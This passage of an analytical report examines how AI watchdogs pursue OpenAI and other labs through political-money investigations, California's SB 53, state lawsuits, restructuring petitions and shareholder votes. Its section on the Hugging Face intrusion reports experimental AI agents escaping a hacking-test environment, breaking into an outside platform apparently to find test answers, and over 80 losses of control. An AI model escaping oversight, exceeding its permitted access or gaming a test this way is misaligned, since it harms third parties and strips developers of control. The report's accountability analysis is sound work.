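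The publishers said they had received no funding, editorial direction or "support of any kind" from Elon Musk, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. This addressed the most obvious suspicion, but it is less informative than a list of who did fund the work. OpenAI later used a subpoena to demand information about the Midas Project's funding. It had earlier declined to comment to The Verge and had not replied to Fortune, where Nolan works, so readers got no response from OpenAI to specific claims.

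### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a suspicious press enquiry from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen supplied the full title of the article in advance and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who could find no reporter of that name publicly connected to the site.

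Johnston then ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures were not conclusive on their own, but the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, provided better evidence. Model Republic reported that the code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a field for background that the AI should use when "writing the story", and references to an "AI interviewer". A public address on the site also returned an internal record of how each article was produced. The median review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last. The site published 42 of the 94 articles even though its own automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

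Together, this evidence is close to proof that AI produced most of the site. Other people could also check the finding themselves, at least until the operators changed the code.

The operators were harder to identify because the site named no owner or editor. Model Republic found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote one of them and reposted another. Several articles matched the interests of Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. This is decent circumstantial evidence that Novus was involved.

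Three further steps led from Novus to OpenAI. Novus's client list included Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, had co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC's largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has since reportedly withdrawn his support. Each step is true or very likely, but together they don't establish the headline's claim that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. Targeted Victory may have hired Novus for something else. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, and many of the others promoted drug makers, property groups or Republican Senate candidates, so the AI industry was at most one customer among several. Johnston was more careful in the text, writing "If I'm right". Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising", which seems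 fair.

Leading the Future then supplied evidence that Johnston had lacked. In a reply quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, the PAC said that a third-party vendor had used Acutus "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This confirmed Johnston's guess about a connection, since the vendor was working for the PAC.

That denial is hard to judge without knowing which vendor was responsible. The PAC's co-founder ran Targeted Victory, so if that firm was responsible, it would be hard to believe he didn't know. If it was Novus or some other subcontractor, the PAC may well have been unaware.

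In May, the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) presented the inference as fact, saying that Johnston's research had exposed Leading the Future as being "behind a fake news site". In August, the headline of Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) linked the site only to the public relations firm, which is about as much as the published evidence supports without the PAC's own admission.

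### The anonymous X accounts

Johnston next worked with Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online influencers. Lorenz already knew about a separate campaign by Build American AI because its marketing agency had invited her to join. The agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Her WIRED report, which the Tech Oversight Project excerpts, describes two influencers who labelled their posts as adverts without naming the group paying for them. This evidence is much stronger than a pattern of similar posts because Lorenz received the offer herself and other influencers confirmed it.

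Lorenz and Johnston together connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One, called "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted the kind of violent language that people around the super PAC had blamed for attacks on Altman. According to the passage that Obsolete quotes, two weeks before an attack on Altman the account posted an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

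Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in June 2026 Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. This is the investigation's firmest result, because the group had good reason to deny the link if it could, and the finding no longer depends on the accuracy of their tracing.

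The admission shows that a vendor hired by Build American AI posed as members of the public. This is astroturfing, paid or organised advocacy made to look like spontaneous public opinion. The admission does not show that Build American AI ordered the accounts, approved the posts or knew about the rifle. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* nevertheless presented the PAC's funding of those posts as fact. The PAC's money may well have reached the vendor, since the PAC funds Build American AI, which hired the vendor. But nobody has published a contract or invoice that shows what the money was for.

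The same newsletter reported that the accounts' posts were shared almost exclusively by people affiliated with the PAC, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, and by the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. If so, these people saw the posts and liked them enough to share them, but that does not show that they commissioned them.

Johnston also had a personal interest in the story. He had written in April that an anonymous account belonging to the "same political machine" was using AI-generated posts to attack him. Working with a journalist from outside his organisation was therefore a sensible precaution.

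### Whether OpenAI or the PAC gave the orders

On 1 June 2026, days before Build American AI's admission, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that the company had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and would be open about it if that changed. It also said that Brockman and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the PAC's activities "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

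OpenAI's statement also said that groups campaigning on AI should be clear about their views, "be honest about whom they represent, and not use tactics like astroturfing". Build American AI fell short of these standards within days, judging by its contractor's conduct. OpenAI did not say what it would do about a group that fell short, and the standards don't commit the company or its executives to withdraw their support.

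Some of these statements are easier to check than others. A donation from OpenAI to a super PAC should appear in election records, but outsiders can hardly test whether OpenAI has "visibility" into the PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies and individuals who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because the figure combines several donors and both kinds of group, and was published almost four months later.

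The best evidence against OpenAI's account comes from Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI. In May he texted a reporter at Transformer that four entities were funding his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. The PAC replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision themselves. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

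Leamer knew who he thought he was working for, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's role. But he said he did not deal with the funders, and he may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, as many people in Washington do. OpenAI's denial also does not rule out that money moved indirectly, because the Brockmans gave $25 million to the PAC, which funds Build American AI.

OpenAI's role in creating the PAC is better established. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has acknowledged that he was consulted while the PAC was being set up, though he says he is no longer involved. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that the PAC's launch announcement described it as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". OpenAI's June statement mentioned neither fact, so it may mislead readers about the past even if it is accurate about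 the present.

The groups' later behaviour is mixed evidence on whether they follow OpenAI's positions. Soon after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit law, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against the legislator who sponsored it. Transformer noted that this closely followed OpenAI's own shift. But the PAC also kept backing candidates who oppose strict rules, which suited its other main funders, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A well-known OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete insisted that the PAC and the company's policy team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

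Nobody has established that OpenAI directed Acutus, the influencers or the anonymous accounts. The evidence against the PAC's leaders is somewhat stronger, but only for the influencer campaign, where the agency in charge said it reported directly to Vlasto. To prove more, an investigator would probably need emails or contracts, which usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit.

Proof that OpenAI directs the PAC may matter less than it seems. Obsolete quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely describe the PAC's positions as what "OpenAI wants". If that is right, the PAC's reputation can help or hurt OpenAI even if the company gives it no instructions. OpenAI could correct the impression by naming the PAC positions it rejects.

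### Whether this work belongs to monitoring safety commitments

A company's promises about elections and lobbying don't concern its models, so they are not safety commitments in the ordinary sense. Watchdogs that investigate political money therefore have to explain why they spend time on it rather than on system cards.

Watchdogs have good reason to investigate governance. OpenAI's safety promises depend on the people who can override them, so it matters whether those people answer to a nonprofit board or to investors, and whether they own shares in a supplier. The restructuring part of the OpenAI Files is therefore relevant to a watchdog's work, even though it contains little about any particular model.

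Watchdogs have a less direct reason to investigate lobbying, which is that it shapes the laws that will determine which of the AI companies' promises anyone can enforce. Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety frameworks. When he ran for Congress, two rival networks of AI super PACs spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, by Sledge's account, and he lost. Watchdogs that only read the frameworks would miss campaigns like this, which are one of the main influences on whether frameworks have any force.

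OpenAI's safety framework used to treat AI-driven political manipulation as a serious risk, and its rules for customers still forbid using its products for campaigning or lobbying. If Acutus ran on OpenAI's models, the site would test whether the company enforces those rules when the offender is politically useful to it. Model Republic raised this possibility but did not establish which models the site used.

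One argument against watchdogs investigating political money is that they are tiny and other people already do it. Reporters and campaign-finance groups know the records well, while hardly anyone else compares model releases with safety policies. Some of the targets may also be too small to justify the effort. One reader of the Acutus investigation called the site deceptive but "largely inconsequential", and with four links on X it can't have had many readers. The reader's verdict seems too dismissive, because a site that sends automated interviewers to its critics can do harm without an audience. But the reader was right that such sites will become common, and a watchdog can't investigate them all.

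The more serious risk is to a watchdog's reputation for fairness. Exposing a super PAC helps its opponents, whether or not the investigator intends it, whereas checking a policy against a system card doesn't require a view on who should win an election. The risk is greater if the watchdog investigates only one side, so a watchdog that objects to hidden money should investigate both. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, for keeping its operations opaque. Campaign Legal Center likewise counts Anthropic, whose executives often call for regulation, among the industry's political donors.

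Watchdogs have the strongest case for doing this work when a company has said something that evidence can test. OpenAI's June statement and its rules on political use both meet that standard. Asking OpenAI whether its models wrote the Acutus articles is a job for a watchdog, but a watchdog could reasonably leave the adverts in a Utah congressional race to Koltai.

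## How watchdog findings reach regulators, courts and lawmakers

A watchdog can show that an AI company broke a promise, but only a court can penalise the company for it. To get a case to court, the watchdog usually has to persuade an attorney general, the chief law officer of an American state, to take it up. California's attorney general matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state and because SB 53 made safety frameworks binding.

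### Who can enforce SB 53

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which sets the penalties under SB 53, lists four ways in which a large developer can break the law:

- It fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
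- It fails to follow its own framework.

The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest of them. A company would probably worry more about the publicity and about what the state's lawyers might find while preparing the case.

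The state can recover the fine only in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General", so a nonprofit can't sue for it, however good its evidence, and neither can a customer or a competitor. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that employee whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but they can win only court orders and legal fees.

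The rule on false statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill. The penalty section has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, so a company that honestly misread its own policy could still owe a fine, though a court would presumably set a lower one.

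Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have to give the date, describe what happened, explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, and few outsiders would know all that. The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only allows it to review reports from the public. It also exempts companies' reports from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office will give the legislature and governor a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names, so a watchdog may never learn what the office concluded about its report.

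### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI thought the model could help someone do serious damage by hacking, especially at scale.

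Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that, under the framework, a High rating for cybersecurity requires special safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. These are separate from safeguards against criminals who might misuse the model. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misbehaviour safeguards in place before release.

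OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards. In the safety report it published with the model, it wrote that they apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It also said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the report was meant to clarify what it had intended.

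OpenAI's version of the rule makes some sense, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm that nobody asked for. That is a reason to write the rule that way in the first place, but SB 53 holds a company to the framework it has published. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode was one of the groups behind SB 53, so Calvin is not neutral. But by calling its own wording ambiguous, OpenAI has more or less conceded that its critics' reading is possible.

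The critics also questioned whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy evaluations (tests of related abilities) and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It had acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is good reason for doubt but not proof, because a model can beat all its rivals and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind. In court the uncertainty would help OpenAI, since the attorney general would have to prove the violation.

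OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the apparent breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law does require very little, which might also make a judge hesitate to treat a late clarification as a serious violation.

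The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it rejected the allegation, is still examining it or never investigated it. Prosecutors have good reasons not to comment, since announcing an inquiry can damage a company that did nothing wrong. But their silence leaves the watchdog without an answer and other companies without guidance on how to interpret their own frameworks.

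In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate framework for regulators. This would make a similar case harder to bring, because the company could now argue that California doesn't enforce promises found only in the Preparedness Framework. There is no public evidence that the allegation prompted OpenAI to write the separate framework. The Midas Project's next allegation under SB 53, in September, concerned missing risk assessments, which are easier to check than the meaning of a disputed sentence.

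### The Hugging Face intrusion and the states' response

California sued OpenAI nine months after the Codex allegation, but over a different matter. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

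Other states acted before California. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states sent Altman a letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, from records of the intrusion to any concerns staff had raised about safeguards. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. They warned that destroying evidence could bring court sanctions.

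The attorneys general's letter helps show what moves officials to act. It links to news reports from Reuters, the BBC and Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's own statement, but cites no watchdog. The attorneys general had a dramatic event, a victim willing to publish details, and reporters with sources inside the company, so they had little need for a watchdog to compare policies with system cards.

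California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

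### Why California did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites two older bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law deals with conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. The introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor any watchdog's findings, but it quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term.

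*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake. The gap comes mostly from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count too, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the intrusion met each of these last requirements.

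The duty to follow a framework might have offered another way in, because frameworks must also cover the risks of using models internally. The California Department of Justice does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But it uses this to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, which is a claim under the older law. That law also allows the court to do more:

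| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Only the attorney general | The attorney general, some other public prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property |
| What they must prove | One of four specific failures | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, in cases brought by public prosecutors |
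| Other remedies | None in the penalty section | Orders to change conduct, and repayment of money wrongly obtained |

The smaller fine could still add up to a large penalty, because the total depends on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each misled user as a violation, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to change them under a court order.

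OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point is partly right, since Anthropic's models have also acted without permission on outside systems, but it doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI misled the public about the problem.

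### What a subpoena can uncover

The complaint includes OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

If both figures count the same kind of event, outsiders could see at most about a third of what OpenAI knew. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI could have used a broader definition for investigators than for the public, and the state has a strong incentive to make the gap look as bad as possible. But even a watchdog that read every system card and blog post would have had no way to discover the other incidents or to know that the list was incomplete.

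A subpoena also has limits. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details about the full set of incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, even an official with compulsory powers had to go to court to get details. The complaint also put the figure of 80 on the public record, which a confidential investigation could not have done. Watchdogs can now ask OpenAI what the other incidents were and check its future disclosures against that number.

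SB 53 already gives the state some information of this kind. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and even within the government the law limits access to people who need to see them. Secrecy is useful because a description of how a model escaped could help somebody steal it or repeat the attack. But it also means watchdogs can't check whether a company tells the state the same thing it tells the public.

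In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, seemed likely to step up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

### Whether nonprofits can go to court themselves

Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in a California court four days before Bonta did, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and says that they "must be stopped".

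The groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
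- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

This is a much broader case than any watchdog's finding about a safety framework. Its opening pages rely on news reports of incidents and on company leaders' statements about the dangers, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

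Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, so they have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. An advocacy group's main loss is usually the staff time it spent responding. The groups are also asking one state judge to stop much of an industry because of risks that have mostly not materialised. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. A narrower suit over one misleading safety claim would be more likely to succeed but would achieve far less.

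Like watchdogs' reports of broken promises, the case could also lead companies to say less, because it uses their own frank warnings against them. This is less likely for the warning to investors, because under securities law a company can also be sued for hiding a serious risk from its shareholders.

Officials have so far had more visible leverage than watchdogs. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training of its most capable models after that filing, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. The filing may not have been the reason for the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the intrusion. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

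### The petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

Nonprofits have had more success with attorneys general when the officials already had a decision to make, as with OpenAI's plan to change its legal form. Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* explains that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had oversight of the change because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and his counterpart Kathy Jennings had oversight because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware.

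The petitioners relied on charity law rather than AI law. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that a nonprofit organised for charitable purposes in California must use all its assets for those purposes, and that the law treats those assets as held in trust and requires the attorney general to protect them. The petition claimed that OpenAI had been violating this duty for years and that removing the company from the nonprofit's control would take the violations to "an entirely new level".

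The main strength of this argument is that nobody has to prove an AI model is dangerous. An attorney general only has to ask whether assets given to a charity still serve its purpose. Public Citizen had made a similar case in earlier letters. In *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, it urged Bonta to investigate and drew on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk complained that the company no longer published details of how it trained its models.

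OpenAI dropped its original plan in May 2025 after discussions with nonprofit groups and both attorneys general, then sought the attorneys general's approval for a revised plan. The OpenAI Files came out the following month, while the two offices were still considering the revised plan.

Both offices let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes California's agreement as binding and mentions this committee among the security commitments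 OpenAI had to make.

The petitioners don't deserve all the credit for these terms. Both attorneys general had a legal duty to review the change regardless of the petitions, and Musk was fighting it in court. But OpenAI did talk to nonprofit groups before it backed down, which is better evidence of influence than most campaigns can produce. Foundations, unions and consumer groups did most of the campaign's work, while AI watchdogs supplied some of the evidence and publicity.

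OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework at will but can't drop a condition of the agreement without the state's consent. However, the conditions depend on people whom OpenAI's own nonprofit appoints. The committee existed throughout the months before the Hugging Face intrusion, yet OpenAI still ran tests that the state now calls reckless. The power to block releases also does little to stop a model from causing harm before anyone proposes to release it.

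Many of the petitioners were unhappy with the result. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argued that evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit showed OpenAI abandoning its mission for profit, and that the agreement did not adequately protect the mission or the billions of dollars attached to it.

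The coalition also sent Bonta a letter about Cerebras, a chipmaker that does business with OpenAI. According to ArcaMax, Cerebras disclosed when it applied to list on the stock market that its shareholders included Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The letter called the holdings "evidence of self-dealing" and cited the section of California law on how a charity may approve a deal in which its own directors have an interest. The filing proves that the four men owned shares, but it can't show whether OpenAI's board knew about them and followed the required procedure. Bonta has the power to demand the board minutes that would show this.

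### The watchdogs' part in passing SB 53

Encode was one of three official sponsors of SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. A legislator, in this case Wiener, introduces the bill. This role gave Encode more influence on the rules for AI companies than a watchdog could get from any single report.

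It had this influence mainly through lobbying. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked experts for advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations those experts published in June 2025. Watchdogs' findings of vague and broken promises gave supporters useful examples, but there is no good evidence that any particular finding changed a vote. The Senate had passed SB 53 37-0, and the committee had approved an earlier version 10-0.

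The sponsors lost much of what would have been most useful to watchdogs. To win over opponents, lawmakers made these changes, among others:

| Subject | Earlier version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for internal models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
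| Certain critical incidents | Could count without causing harm | Count only if they cause harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The change to the definition of incidents proved the most damaging. Less than a year later, the Hugging Face intrusion exposed a serious loss of control that injured nobody. The confidentiality of internal assessments also mattered, because the intrusion involved experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Under the earlier version, watchdogs might have been able to read OpenAI's assessment of the risks of using such models. That would not have revealed the escape, but it would have let them ask sooner whether the precautions matched the risks.

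The sponsors may still have been right to accept the changes. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and although Anthropic supported this one, industry groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. Even a weak law gives watchdogs a published framework and a legal duty to point to, and legislators can add to it later. Illinois has since passed the independent audit requirement that California left out.

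### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a public letter to Newsom that August, it argued against burdening smaller companies with rules meant for large ones, saying that early-stage teams often cannot absorb costs that large firms can.

A year later OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. In a LinkedIn post of 21 August, its global affairs team called for two additions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Developers would have to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These proposals directly address what had gone wrong in July.

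Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from younger rivals, but that they might also be necessary. The moat argument is weaker while the strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, since few start-ups earn that much, but it would become stronger if California lowered the threshold. The rules would also affect OpenAI's large competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had an obvious interest in a law that imposed the same burden on others.

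The timing suggests that watchdogs did not prompt OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, though they had been asking for stricter rules for years. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing the intrusion and less than three weeks after the letter from the 15 attorneys general. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, also links the request to the intrusion. By then OpenAI could expect tougher rules whatever it said, and a company that proposes rules has a better chance of shaping them.

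The two additions would help watchdogs only indirectly. A duty to monitor would give the attorney general another violation to look for, but outsiders would see the results only if the law also required companies to publish them.

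## How watchdogs try to move investors, customers, employees and the public

A watchdog that can't interest an attorney general can still appeal to the public and the people an AI company depends on. None of them can fine the company, but investors, customers and employees can withdraw their money, business or labour, and an angry public can make all three harder to keep.

### What shareholders have voted on

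Investors can refuse to fund a company, sell its shares or vote against its directors. They can also file a shareholder proposal, which is usually a request for a report on some risk, and all shareholders then vote on it. Boards can normally ignore the result, but a large vote against them is embarrassing and gives big investors a reason to ask questions in private.

AI is now a common subject. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), from a firm that advises investors on how to vote, counts at least ten AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, the first time the number reached double figures. Microsoft (2025) published exact results for its own meeting, and PRI, an investor network, lists an Alphabet vote on advertising. The main results were:

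| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Assessment of AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14.3% (2025) |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 12.3% (2025), 12.2% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI in the audit committee | 3.7% (2026) |
| Amazon | Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
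| Amazon | AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% (2026) |
| Meta | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| Microsoft | Report on human rights checks, including misuse by customers | 26.3% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 13.4% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% (2025) |

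Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. New, less popular proposals pulled the 2026 average down, while resubmitted ones did about as well as before, so the latest fall probably doesn't mean that investors were losing interest. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

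These votes provide very little evidence about safety commitments, because none of the ten proposals at Alphabet in 2026 or the six at Microsoft in 2025 was about whether the company was following its safety framework. A watchdog could help a shareholder write one that was, for example a request that Alphabet publish its risk assessment whenever it releases a much stronger version of a model. That practice would have settled most of the argument about Deep Think.

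A small group of shareholders can attract many votes. The 60 filers of a human rights proposal at Microsoft held about $80 million of the company's shares in 2025, but holders of 1.3 billion shares voted for it. The proposal is on the ballot again on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), and this time the filers hold more than $300 million in shares.

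### Founders who can outvote everyone else

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders own less than a fifth of the company by value, but they hold special shares that carry ten votes each. These shares give them 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, enough to defeat any shareholder proposal they oppose.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a firm that sells data from company filings, estimates how shareholders other than the holders of ten-vote shares voted. It assumes that all the ten-vote shares backed the board and removes them from the count. Support then rises from 12.2% to 37.6% for the proposal on AI data, and from 9.3% to 28.6% for the one on misinformation.

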